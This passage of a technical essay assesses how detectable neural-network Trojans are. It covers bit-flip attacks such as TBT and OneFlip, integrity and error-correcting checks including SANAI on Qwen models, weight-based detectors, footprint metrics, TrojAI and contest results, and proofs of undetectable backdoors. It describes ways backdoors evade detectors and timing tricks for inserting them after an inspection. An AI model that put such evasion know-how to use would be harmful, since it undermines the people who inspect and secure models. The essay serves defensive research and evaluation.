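Suppose an inspector has a trusted copy of a network, picks 1% of the weights at random and compares them with the copy. If the attacker changed k weights, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about

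1 − 0.99^k

The table applies this formula to attacks from earlier sections. The last column shows how much of the network the inspector would have to sample for a 95% chance of finding a change.

| Changed weights | Example | Chance with a 1% sample | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OneFlip | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | TBT, smallest version | 10% | 26% |
| 97 | TBT, recommended version | 62% | 3% |
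| 150 | TBT on VGG-16 | 78% | 2% |
| 5,120 | Trojan NN | nearly 100% | 0.06% |

Changing fewer weights helps the attacker against this inspector, but the advantage shrinks if the inspector repeats the check. If the inspector takes a fresh 1% sample every hour for a day, the chance of finding at least one of ten changed weights rises to 91%. If only one weight was changed, the chance of finding it is still only 21%.

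Random sampling is also a poor way to look for TBT, because the attack changes only last-layer weights that feed the target class. In the ResNet-18 that Rakin and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10, the last layer has 5,120 weights, or 512 for each class. An attack that changes 150 weights therefore changes 29% of the weights for one class. An inspector who compared only the last layer with a clean copy would check less than 0.05% of the network's weights and would find the Trojan whether it changed 10 weights or 188.

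In practice, someone with a trusted copy has little reason to sample weights, since comparing all of them takes little compute. Comparing a hash of all the weights, like BridgeHammer's SHA-256 fingerprint, with a trusted one is even simpler. The hashes differ whether one bit was flipped or all 11 million weights were retrained, so the number of changed weights doesn't affect whether the owner notices through this check.

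### Checks that repair small changes

Changing fewer weights can even be a disadvantage for the attacker if an error-correcting code protects them. Such a code stores extra bits, called parity, computed from a group of data bits. If some data bits later flip, they no longer match the parity, and a program can often work out which ones are wrong. Each code can repair only a limited number of errors per group, so a few scattered flips are the easiest to repair.

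Rahaman and colleagues' scheme, SANAI, hides the parity in the least important bits of the network's own weights. They tested it on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They flipped the sign bits of randomly chosen weights in batches of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, with 20 trials for each batch size. SANAI detected the flips and restored the exact weights in all 140 trials. It raised no false alarms when it checked almost 12 million groups of weights in the unaltered model.

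Random flips do not implant a Trojan, but this kind of check tests only whether the bits match the parity, so the purpose of the flips makes no difference. The perfect score was expected because each group in this test contained 12 weights and the code could repair 12 errors. A sign flip changes one bit per weight, so even flipping every sign in a group would produce only 12 errors.

Where the flips fell mattered more. In these trials, they all fell within the 10% of weights that SANAI protected. In another test on the same model, Rahaman and colleagues chose which weights to protect by their magnitude, and all ten flips of a deliberate attack fell outside the protected set. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 25.8%, about what guessing would give. The intact model scored 45.6%. When the researchers used gradients to choose the protected weights,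 SANAI repaired the same ten flips completely.

Detection also depends on how the check is designed. The same researchers built two hardware versions that check weights on their way from memory to the processor. The first detects any single flipped bit. The second detects every flip of the second-highest bit and about half the flips of the next one down, but it misses every flip of the top bit, which changes a weight the most. Only the first version would therefore detect a Trojan that needs one top-bit flip, even though the number of changed weights is the same in both cases.

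An attacker generally has to flip more bits to get past a code that repairs errors. In an undefended Qwen2-0.5B, 26 flips made the model's text predictions useless. With SANAI, an attacker who knew how the code grouped the weights needed roughly 600 flips to do the same damage. The code could not repair that many errors in the affected groups, but it still detected them.

Rakin and colleagues considered integrity checks, but argue that Rowhammer attacks have become strong enough to bypass error-correcting memory and SGX, Intel's hardware protection for sensitive data. This is a fair warning against relying on any single check, but it isn't evidence that a low count helps. Ordinary error-correcting memory copes best with one or two wrong bits in a word, so it would handle eighty-four isolated flips more easily than several flips in the same word.

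A check of the weights can also find an attack that is almost invisible in the model's behaviour. SilentStriker makes a language model's answers worse while keeping its text fluent. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, 160 flips lowered the MMLU score from 78.5% to 76.0%. The test had 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the scores alone would give little reason to suspect an attack. SANAI flagged all 160 groups that the attack altered.

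### A small change with a large effect

All these checks need some record of the original network. Without one, an inspector has to judge whether the network looks unusual. A Trojan has to override the network's usual answer, and when it changes fewer weights, each one has to contribute more. A network with ten altered weights may therefore look no more normal than one with ten million.

Take an attack that, like TBT, edits only last-layer weights that feed the target class. If it changes k of these weights by at most m each, the most it can add to the target class's score on a triggered image is

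k × m × a

where a is the largest output, on that image, of the neurons those weights connect to the target class. Suppose an attack is already at this limit. To get the same effect from a tenth as many weights, the attacker must change each weight ten times as much, find a trigger that makes the neurons ten times as active, or combine the two. A lower count can therefore make the remaining changes easier to see. OneFlip, which changes a single weight, needs a trigger that makes one neuron unusually active.

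Experiments on removing Trojans give a rough idea of how much such concentration matters. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas tried nine removal methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Four of the methods prune the network by disabling neurons that seem to belong to a Trojan. The other five fine-tune the network, training it further in ways meant to remove the Trojan. All 12 earlier attacks in the study failed against at least one of these methods.

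One of the 12, DFBA, inserts a Trojan without training by altering a single neuron in each layer except the last. The table compares it with four attacks that train the whole network, including the researchers' own, Grond. The last two columns give the average attack success rate after each type of removal.

| Attack | What it changes | ASR before (%) | ASR after pruning (%) | ASR after fine-tuning (%) |
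|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBA | One neuron per layer, except the last | 100 | 5.0 | 54.6 |
| WaNet | Whole network | 99.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| BadNets | Whole network | 100 | 33.9 | 29.8 |
| Narcissus | Whole network | 99.6 | 84.5 | 64.2 |
| Grond | Whole network | 98.0 | 91.7 | 93.4 |

All four pruning methods cut DFBA's success rate to below 10%, and three of them lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. One of those three, CLP, uses no images. It calculates from the weights how strongly each neuron can amplify a change in its input, and disables the neurons with unusually high values. CLP cut DFBA's success rate to 9.6%, while the success rate of BadNets, which changes every weight, fell only to 49.0%.

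Fine-tuning was less reliable against DFBA. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to 10.1%, and a method that targets unusually large weights reduced it to 5.2%. Another method left it at 57.6%, and the remaining two, I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U), left it at 100%. I-BAU searches for input changes that mislead the network and trains the network to resist them. BTI-DBF(U) reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it. Xu and Koffas note that a reconstructed trigger may not be the real one, which may explain why BTI-DBF(U) failed against DFBA.

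Grond was the most resistant to both types of removal. In the version shown, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training images, and no removal method reduced the attack's success rate below 80%. With 1% poisoned, the success rate after pruning averaged 92.6%. On German traffic signs, the success rate averaged 86.4% across three removal methods, although one of them reduced it to 71.8%.

Ranking these attacks by Stealthiness Ratio would give a very different order. We calculate that even if DFBA changed 100,000 weights, its ratio would be about 100 times Grond's. The four whole-network attacks would all have ratios close to zero, although their average success rates after pruning ranged from 2.6% to 91.7%.

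Xu and Koffas explain the results by how widely a Trojan spreads its effect. They measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the trigger, and found that the earlier attacks relied on a few neurons that reacted far more than the rest. Pruning can remove such neurons with little harm to the network's ordinary performance. Grond spreads the effect over neurons throughout the network, so disabling a few of them weakens the Trojan less. The attacks also differ in their triggers and training, so we can't tell from the table alone whether spreading explains the results. But when the researchers added the same spreading step to other attacks, most became more resistant.

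These results are about removal, which is different from detection. A defender can prune every network without deciding which ones contain a Trojan, whereas a detector has to make that decision and is of little use if it also flags many clean networks. DFBA's failure against pruning suggests that its altered neurons stand out, but we can't infer from it how often a detector would find them or how many false alarms it would raise. A Trojan could also be easy to detect and hard to remove. Xu and Koffas also tested Grond against detectors, and report that it evaded five that inspect models and two that inspect inputs.

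### Detecting a Trojan from the last layer

Some detectors need only the suspect network's weights, with no trusted copy and no images. One of these looks at the same part of the network that TBT changes. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, average the last-layer weights that feed each class and check whether the highest average stands apart from the others. Their measure is

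Q = (highest average − second-highest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

For a network with eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. If seven of the averages range from −0.010 to 0 and the eighth is 0.005, Q is 0.33 and the network passes. If the eighth is 0.010 instead, Q is 0.50 and the network fails, with the eighth class as the suspected target.

The target class should stand out because of how most attackers train a Trojan. Training moves a class's weights in the direction of the features found in images with that label. In a Trojaned network, the images labeled as the target class include triggered images from every other class, so the target's weights pick up features from all of them. In most image classifiers these features cannot be negative, so the additions tend to raise the average of those weights.

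Fields and colleagues tested the method on 174 Trojaned and 502 clean models from the public benchmark TrojAI. When the trigger was a small coloured patch, the method detected 98% of the Trojaned models and falsely flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It did worse when the trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole image, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper gives the miss rate as 2% in its text and 16.3% in its table, both with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

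Attackers who poisoned more of the training data tended to leave a clearer signature. The correlation between the poisoned share and Q was 0.27 for patches and 0.51 for filters. Ordinary training adjusts every weight, so the changed-weight count would be about the same for all these models and could not have predicted which were easier to detect.

When an attack edits weights directly, changing fewer of them makes it harder for this method to detect. Ten changes to 8-bit weights can raise the average of a class's 512 weights by at most about 5 steps, while 150 changes can raise it by up to about 75. Direct editing also skips the training that normally raises the target's average, and the average may hardly move if some weights go up and others go down. Fields and colleagues designed their test for Trojans inserted during training, so their 98% result is little evidence of how well it would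 work against TBT.

A later detector, HTell, is designed to avoid this weakness. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, argue that detectors based on a single weight statistic can be unstable, because a Trojan might make the target class's last-layer weights larger overall, adjust only some of them or raise the class's bias. HTell therefore tests the last layer's behaviour by feeding random numbers straight into it, without using an image, and measuring how strongly each class responds. A clean network should spread its responses fairly evenly, while a Trojaned one tends to favour the target class.

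Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 Trojaned and 700 clean models. It detected 99.03% of the Trojaned models and raised false alarms on 2.11% of the clean ones. The 21 types of attack included bit flips and direct parameter edits, so the benchmark was not limited to attacks that retrain the whole network.

HTell missed 0.97% of the 6,000 models, or about 58. If only a few dozen of the models came from bit-flip attacks, HTell could have missed all of them and still reached 99% overall. The result makes it harder to assume that changing few weights protects a Trojan from detection, but determining whether it does would require a separate hit rate for bit-flip attacks, ideally broken down by the number of changed weights.

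### Inserting the Trojan after the inspection

Rakin and colleagues' main argument that TBT is hard to detect concerns timing. They accept that existing defences had detected several well-known Trojans, which they say makes most earlier attacks "essentially impractical". But those defences inspect a network before it goes into service, so a TBT attacker can wait until the network has passed and then flip the bits while it is running. Because constant inspection would take too much computing, they call TBT "practically immune" to all the defences proposed at the time.

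This is a good argument for attacking late, but it applies equally to a Trojan that changes every weight. Suppose someone with access to a company's servers replaces an inspected network with a BadNets version. The earlier inspection cannot detect it, even though all 11 million weights may be different and the Stealthiness Ratio is almost zero. If a vendor instead uses TBT to change 97 weights before delivering a network, the customer can still run every available detector on it, despite the high ratio.

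The argument also depends on nobody checking the network again. In 2019 there was some reason to think repeated checks would be too slow. According to Yu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse, a detector from that time that tries to reconstruct the trigger, needs more than eight days to check a network with 250 classes. HTell takes about 13 milliseconds per network, so an owner worried about late changes could run it every few minutes using almost no computing time.

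Integrity checks also add little overhead. The BridgeHammer prototype hashed its larger network in about a fifth of a second, so an hourly check would use less than 0.01% of the system's time. An attacker who flipped the bits just after one check would have almost an hour before the next. The hardware checker that detects every single flip avoids this gap because it examines the weights whenever the processor loads them. Rahaman and colleagues report that it adds 0.41% to the chip's area and no delay.

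These checks have to examine the weights that the running program uses. Hashing the file on disk would not reveal a flip in memory. Hashing the original memory locations would not reveal Deep-TROJ, which makes the program read from somewhere else. The attacker might also tamper with the trusted record. In each case, the check misses the Trojan because it doesn't cover what the attacker changed, and it would still miss the Trojan if ten times as many weights were changed.

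The number of changes affects whether a late attack is possible, because an attacker who relies on memory faults can produce only a limited number of flips. But if two attacks are both within that limit, the one with fewer changes has no extra advantage from its timing. For example, Trojans with 48 and 97 changed weights would both be inserted too late for the original inspection to catch them.

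## Measuring stealth by footprints and by detector error

The number of changed weights affects how hard some attacks are to carry out, but it poorly predicts who will notice the Trojan. Researchers can study that more directly by measuring the traces a Trojan leaves, or by running detectors on many networks and counting the detection errors.

### Latent stealthiness and footprints

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli and colleagues use "latent stealthiness" to mean how hard it is to tell a Trojaned system from a clean one under every relevant inspection. Attack papers would ideally measure this, but nobody can observe it, because no finite set of tests covers every possible inspection. Researchers can instead observe footprints, which are measurable differences between clean and Trojaned behaviour in the inputs, the internal features or the parameters.

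The researchers ran ten attacks on ResNet-18 with four image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two smaller versions of ImageNet, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. They tried nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates on each dataset. The tenth, DFBA, needs no training data, so it has no poisoning rate. They scored the resulting 76 configurations on 16 metrics.

One of the metrics for inputs is the Euclidean norm of the change that the trigger makes to the image:

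ℓ2 = √( Σ (T(x)_i − x_i)² )

Here x_i is one pixel value and T(x)_i is the same value after the trigger has been added. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch has an average ℓ2 of 2.84, while Blend, an attack that fades a second picture into the whole image, has 4.92. The order reverses for the largest change to any single pixel value, which is 0.81 for BadNets and 0.19 for Blend, because the patch changes a few pixels a lot and blending changes all of them a little. We can't tell from either number which trigger a person would notice first.

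For features, the researchers look at the network's last internal representation of each image, reduced to a point on a two-dimensional map. They then ask whether triggered images land among the ordinary images of the target class. For triggered images that originally belonged to class p, they calculate

DBI_p = (S_target + S_p) / M

S_target is the average distance of ordinary target-class images from their centre, S_p is the same for the triggered images, and M is the distance between the two centres. If both groups have a spread of 1, the result is 0.5 when their centres are 4 apart and 2 when they are 1 apart. The metric, called CDBI, averages this result over all the original classes, and a higher value means more overlap and a smaller footprint. With 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, BadNets scores 0.63 and Adap-Patch, an attack designed to blend in at this level, scores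 3.42.

CDBI depends on how one draws the map. Redrawing it changed the values by 12% to 14%, and on two of three datasets the ranking of attacks agreed only moderately with a ranking from the unreduced features. CDBI is useful for comparing attacks on the same kind of map, but a score of 3.42 means little on its own.

For parameters, one metric is trigger-activated change (TAC). An image network's layers consist of channels, each of which looks for one kind of pattern across the image. If a_j(x) is the output of channel j for image x, then

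TAC_j = average over images of ‖ a_j(T(x)) − a_j(x) ‖

This metric measures how strongly a channel reacts to the trigger, and the reported figure is the largest value in the last convolutional layer. A high value means that the Trojan works through a channel that reacts far more than it should, the kind that pruning removes.

### A small footprint in one place, a large one in another

To compare metrics with different units, Tajalli and colleagues converted each attack's scores to percentiles within a dataset and averaged them. In the table, 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest.

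| Attack | Inputs | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack has the smallest footprint in all three columns. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour shades in an image, has the smallest footprint in the inputs but one of the largest in the parameters. Grond is the most balanced, though its input footprint is still near the middle of the range. Xu, Koffas and two co-authors, who designed Grond, call it comprehensively stealthy, but by stealth they mean resistance to defences, and an attack can resist a set of defences while leaving a trace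 that those defences are not designed to detect.

The researchers also checked whether the metrics agree on the order of attacks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two metrics put the attacks in the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means no relation. These are the averages within datasets:

| Metrics compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 |
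| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 |

The correlation of −0.28 suggests that attacks with fainter triggers tend to leave larger traces in the network. Xu, Koffas and their co-authors say this is possibly because a fainter trigger changes the image less, so the network has to react more strongly to detect it. When Tajalli and colleagues pooled the datasets, the correlation was −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.07, so the evidence is still thin and there may be no general relation. They resampled whole attacks to calculate the interval, because configurations of the same attack share a trigger and so are not independent.

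The evidence is firmer for the broader result that metrics of the same kind agree much better than metrics of different kinds. In the pooled data, the average gap in agreement is 0.50, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62. Some of the agreement within a kind is automatic, since two of the input metrics are the same quantity on different scales. Removing three metrics that are derived from others reduces the gap to 0.35, but its interval still excludes zero.

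### When the attack has failed

A Trojan attack that fails leaves almost no footprint. With 0.3% of Imagenette poisoned, BppAttack succeeded 1.0% of the time and had a TAC of 0.39, the lowest in the study. With 5% poisoned, it succeeded 73.6% of the time and had a TAC of 59.2.

Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their rankings without the weak attacks. Requiring a success rate of at least 60% removed 15 of the 76 configurations, and requiring 80% removed 25. The attack with the smallest footprint in each of the three places stayed the same. The rankings within each place were also fairly stable. Kendall's τ, which compares two orderings pair by pair, was at least 0.91 for inputs and for features. For parameters, it was 0.94 at the 60% cut-off and 0.76 at the 80% cut-off.

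A composite ranking that merges all three places was less stable, with a τ of 0.73 at the first cut-off and 0.56 at the second. Ten attacks form 45 pairs, so by our arithmetic about six pairs swapped order at the first cut-off and ten at the second. Ten pairs is more than a fifth of the comparisons, so anyone who publishes a single overall ranking would have to explain why it depends this much on the threshold for a working attack.

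The stricter cut-off left only one configuration each for Adap-Patch and Grond, so either could have won through a lucky training run. The researchers retrained each one 14 times. All 15 Grond networks had lower values than any of 28 comparison networks on two of the three parameter metrics, and Adap-Patch did equally well on two of the three feature metrics. Grond overlapped with the comparison networks on the third parameter metric, TAC, and Adap-Patch overlapped with them on the third feature metric.

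### How an average hides a footprint

DFBA concentrates its Trojan in single neurons, and its TAC on CIFAR-10 is 413, compared with 3.9 for BadNets with 5% poisoning. On a third parameter metric, however, DFBA appears stealthier than BadNets.

This metric, TUP, looks for channels that both react to the trigger and have a strong influence on the rest of the network:

TUP_j = (TAC_j in the Trojaned network / TAC_j in a clean network) × UCLC_j

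UCLC_j, which the pruning method CLP uses, is an upper bound on how much channel j can amplify a change in its input. A large trigger causes a reaction in any network, so the division compares the network with a clean one to isolate the reaction that the Trojan added. But the published score is the average over all channels in the last convolutional layer, where DFBA scores 10.2 and BadNets scores 16.2.

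For example, suppose that a layer has 512 channels. In one network, a single channel scores 1,000 and the others score 1, for an average of about 3. In another, every channel scores 5. The second network has the higher average, although sorting the channels by score would immediately reveal the outlier in the first. Averaging is probably the main reason for DFBA's low score, though Tajalli and colleagues point out that the metric also misses influential channels in other layers.

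Averaging across the three places has the same effect. From the percentiles above, BppAttack averages 0.51 overall and Narcissus 0.55, even though people looking at the image mostly miss BppAttack, while Narcissus's trigger alters the image more than any other in the study.

### What to report

Tajalli and colleagues want a paper that claims stealth to say which footprint it means, and a paper that claims broad stealth to give at least one metric for each place. With the threat model, poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate, their template asks for:

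- for inputs, a pixel-level measure and a perceptual one, where possible;
- for features, a measure of how far triggered and ordinary images separate overall, plus one such as CDBI if the triggered images may split up by original class;
- for parameters, both the reaction to the trigger and the influence on later layers, if the evaluator can see inside the network.

The parameter metrics work best on convolutional networks. TAC and UCLC have no direct equivalent for vision transformers, which lack convolutional channels, so the researchers omitted those figures for the transformer they tested. They also found that training the same network again changes UCLC and TAC by about 17%, so a small difference between two attacks may be noise.

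They also warn that attackers can game any fixed benchmark by optimising against its metrics. Grond shows how this might look. Its training limits channels that can strongly amplify a change, which is what UCLC measures, and UCLC is also a factor in TUP. Grond clearly beats the comparison networks on these two metrics but not on TAC. It also resisted removal better than the other attacks, so its stealth isn't just a product of the metrics, but a low UCLC is weaker evidence of stealth when an attack is designed to have one.

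A larger limitation is that a defender cannot calculate most footprints. Calculating ℓ2 or TAC requires the trigger, and CDBI requires the poisoned images. Of the 16 metrics, only UCLC can be calculated from the network's weights alone. The others suit a researcher who planted the Trojan and wants to know what traces it left. When Tajalli and colleagues compared footprints with the results of ten defences, each kind of footprint was most informative about defences that look for Trojans where that footprint is measured. No metric predicted the results of all ten, so finding out whether a defender would catch a Trojan requires running detectors.

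### Hit rates, false alarms and rare Trojans

A detector usually gives each network a score, and its user flags every network above some threshold. Two rates describe the result:

Hit rate = 100 × (Trojaned networks flagged) / (all Trojaned networks)

False-alarm rate = 100 × (clean networks flagged) / (all clean networks)

Neither is informative alone. A detector that flags everything has a perfect hit rate, and one that flags nothing never raises a false alarm.

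Even both rates together do not show how seriously to take an alarm, because that also depends on how common Trojans are. If a share π of networks contain a Trojan, and the hit rate h and false-alarm rate f are written as proportions, the share of alarms that are correct is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

HTell, the detector that feeds random numbers into the last layer, had a hit rate of 99.03% and a false-alarm rate of 2.11%. We applied those rates to 100,000 networks.

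| Share with a Trojan | Trojaned networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,515 | 1,055 | 98% |
| 1% | 990 | 2,089 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 2,108 | 4.5% |

Benchmarks often contain at least as many Trojaned networks as clean ones, so nearly every alarm is correct. Nobody knows what share of the networks people download are Trojaned, but if it is one in a thousand, about 21 of every 22 alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

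The detector would still be useful. In the last row, it narrows 100,000 networks down to about 2,200 and misses only one Trojan. An alarm isn't proof of a Trojan, so the owner could then run a slower, more thorough check on those 2,200.

### The area under the curve

Lowering the detection threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Plotting the first against the second for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the detector without requiring a choice of threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen Trojaned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

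For example, if three Trojaned networks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs to compare. The Trojaned network has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83.

Detectors with the same AUC can have different false alarm rates, which matter most when Trojans are rare. A detector that scores 98% of Trojaned networks above every clean network, and the other 2% below every clean network, has an AUC of 0.98 and can catch 98% of Trojans without a false alarm. A detector that scores 2% of clean networks above every Trojaned network, and ranks the rest correctly, also has an AUC of 0.98, but it cannot catch any Trojan without flagging at least 2% of clean networks. An owner who scans thousands of downloads would much prefer the first detector.

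### How TrojAI scored detectors

IARPA's TrojAI programme asked research teams to build detectors. For each round, the organisers released one set of networks for training, kept a second hidden on their own servers for testing and held back a third. Reese and colleagues explain in the final report that teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours and use the scores to tune it to the test set. The organisers could use the third set to check for such tuning.

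At first the main score was cross-entropy, which penalises a wrong answer more when the detector gives it a higher probability. If a detector puts the probability of a Trojan at p and the network is clean, the penalty is −ln(1 − p). This is 0.9 when p is 0.6, 4.6 when p is 0.99 and infinite when p is 1, although all three are false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, so the programme switched to the AUC as its main score.

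In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) report both scores for one detector on six rounds. They treated each network's weights as a list of numbers, picked the thousand or so that best separated clean from Trojaned networks in the training set, and fitted a linear classifier to them.

| Round | Task | AUC | Cross-entropy | Best AUC by another method |
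|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Learning to act in a simulation | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Learning to act in a simulation | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The two scores can diverge widely. In round 16, the detector's cross-entropy was 0.69, the same as if it had answered "50%" for every network, yet it ranked a Trojaned network above a clean one 89% of the time.

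In round 13, the same method did hardly better than guessing. The test networks in that round differed from the training networks in their triggers and in other ways. Only one team scored above 0.8, using a form of trigger inversion. Most of the other high scores in the table therefore depend on the defender having examples of the kind of Trojan being looked for. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 example networks.

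How the organisers made the networks also matters. If all the networks start from the same public network, a detector can subtract that network's weights and examine only the difference. Reese and colleagues write that this makes detection significantly easier, which is why TrojAI trained networks from scratch where it could. It couldn't do this for large language models because of the cost.

The programme also made the later rounds harder by publishing fewer examples, in some cases only one clean network and one Trojaned one. Its conclusions in January 2026 were mixed. Detectors that worked for images often failed on text, and adapting them took significant work. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete and too computationally demanding for large language models, partly because there are so many possible text inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept instead of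 a fixed phrase. A high AUC on small image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on large language models.

### Evading today's detectors

TrojAI mainly tested detectors. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that also tested attackers. In its main detection track, entrants had to identify the half of a set of image classifiers that contained Trojans, which the organisers had designed to be hard to find. The best of three well-known detectors had an AUC of 0.74, and the winning entry had 0.9998.

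In another track, entrants had to plant Trojans in 200 small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each Trojan had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on the networks and scored each entrant by the highest of the three AUCs, where lower was better. This score comes closer to measuring stealth than any metric based on counting weights, because it tests the attack against actual detectors, uses the result from the most successful one and rules out Trojans that don't work.

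The winner brought the score down to 0.49, so none of the three detectors did better than guessing, and the Trojans were perfectly hidden by that measure.

For the final round, the organisers made 1,000 new digit-classification networks, Trojaned half of them using the method of the team with the second-best evasion score, and invited entrants to find the Trojans.

| Networks | Detectors | AUC |
|---|---|---|
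| Standard Trojans | Best of the three in the evasion track | 0.94 |
| Organisers' hard-to-detect Trojans | Best of the three in the evasion track | 0.74 |
| Second-placed evasion entry | Best of the three in the evasion track | 0.53 |
| Final round, made with the same method | Three well-known detectors | 0.49 to 0.60 |
| Final round | Two best new entries | 1.00 |

Two teams, one of which had also won the evasion track, separated the Trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. The Trojans had left a clear footprint that the earlier detectors did not test for. Mazeika and colleagues write that attacks that evade existing detectors "may still be discovered with stronger detectors".

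Huster and colleagues found the same thing within a single TrojAI round, round 11. The overall size of a ResNet's weights was no better than chance at telling clean networks from Trojaned ones, even though a Trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of the weights in each layer separately was right 64% of the time, and their linear classifier, working from individual weights, had an AUC of 1.0 on that round's ResNets. Someone who used only the first measurement would have concluded that the Trojans left no trace in the weights.

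So when a paper shows that an attack evades five or ten detectors, a defender who relies on those detectors will probably miss the Trojan. The result doesn't show that the Trojan leaves no trace that another method could find.

A perfect score in a contest also has limits, because the final-round networks were small and one method produced all the Trojans. A defender facing an unfamiliar attack is more like the teams in TrojAI's round 13.

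### A definition that covers every efficient detector

No list of detectors can show that a Trojan is undetectable, but a proof might. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define the term by comparing two ways of producing a network. One is an honest training procedure, which gives a network f. The other is the attacker's procedure, which gives a Trojaned network f′ and a secret key for setting the Trojan off. Let A be any detector, with an output of 1 meaning "Trojaned". The Trojan is undetectable if, for every A that runs in a reasonable time,

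| Pr[A(f′) = 1] − Pr[A(f) = 1] | ≤ n^(−ω(1))

The first probability is the detector's hit rate and the second is its false-alarm rate. The definition requires every detector to flag Trojaned and clean networks at almost exactly the same rate, for an AUC of about 0.5. The number n is a security parameter, similar to the length of a cryptographic key. The right-hand side stands for a gap that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. "Reasonable time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

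There are three versions, depending on what the detector may examine. In the weakest, it gets only statistics such as the average error on ordinary data, much like a customer who measures clean accuracy. In the black-box version, it can run the network on any inputs and observe the outputs. In the white-box version, it gets the full description of the network, including every weight.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can achieve the black-box version with any network, provided that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Without the key, nobody could feasibly find an input on which the original and altered networks differ, so a test of prediction agreement would show complete agreement. The proof does not cover someone who inspects the network itself, and the researchers say such a person might detect the change.

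Their white-box results are stronger but much narrower. They apply to two training methods, both of which build a simple network from randomly drawn features. The attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one method, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard even for quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group in a random network of connections. Cryptographers widely believe the lattice assumption, and proposals for quantum-resistant encryption rely on it, but nobody has proved it.

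None of this shows that the attacks in the earlier sections are undetectable. The white-box proofs do not cover a ResNet trained in the usual way, and the researchers leave other popular training methods as an open question. They also think that attacks based on poisoned data probably do not meet their definition, because existing statistical defences can detect traces of them. The definition depends on whether the finished network looks like one that honest training could have produced, not on how many weights were changed.

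Even a Trojaned network that satisfies the white-box definition differs from a clean one, because whoever holds the key can trigger the Trojan. Under the theorem, finding the difference without the key would take too much computing. The theorem does not rule out defences that work without inspecting the network. For example, a customer who supplied the random numbers for training, and could verify that the vendor had used them, would block the white-box attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues note that proving this to the customer would take the vendor considerably more work, and that such an arrangement is much harder when the customer is also paying for the vendor's expertise in designing the training.
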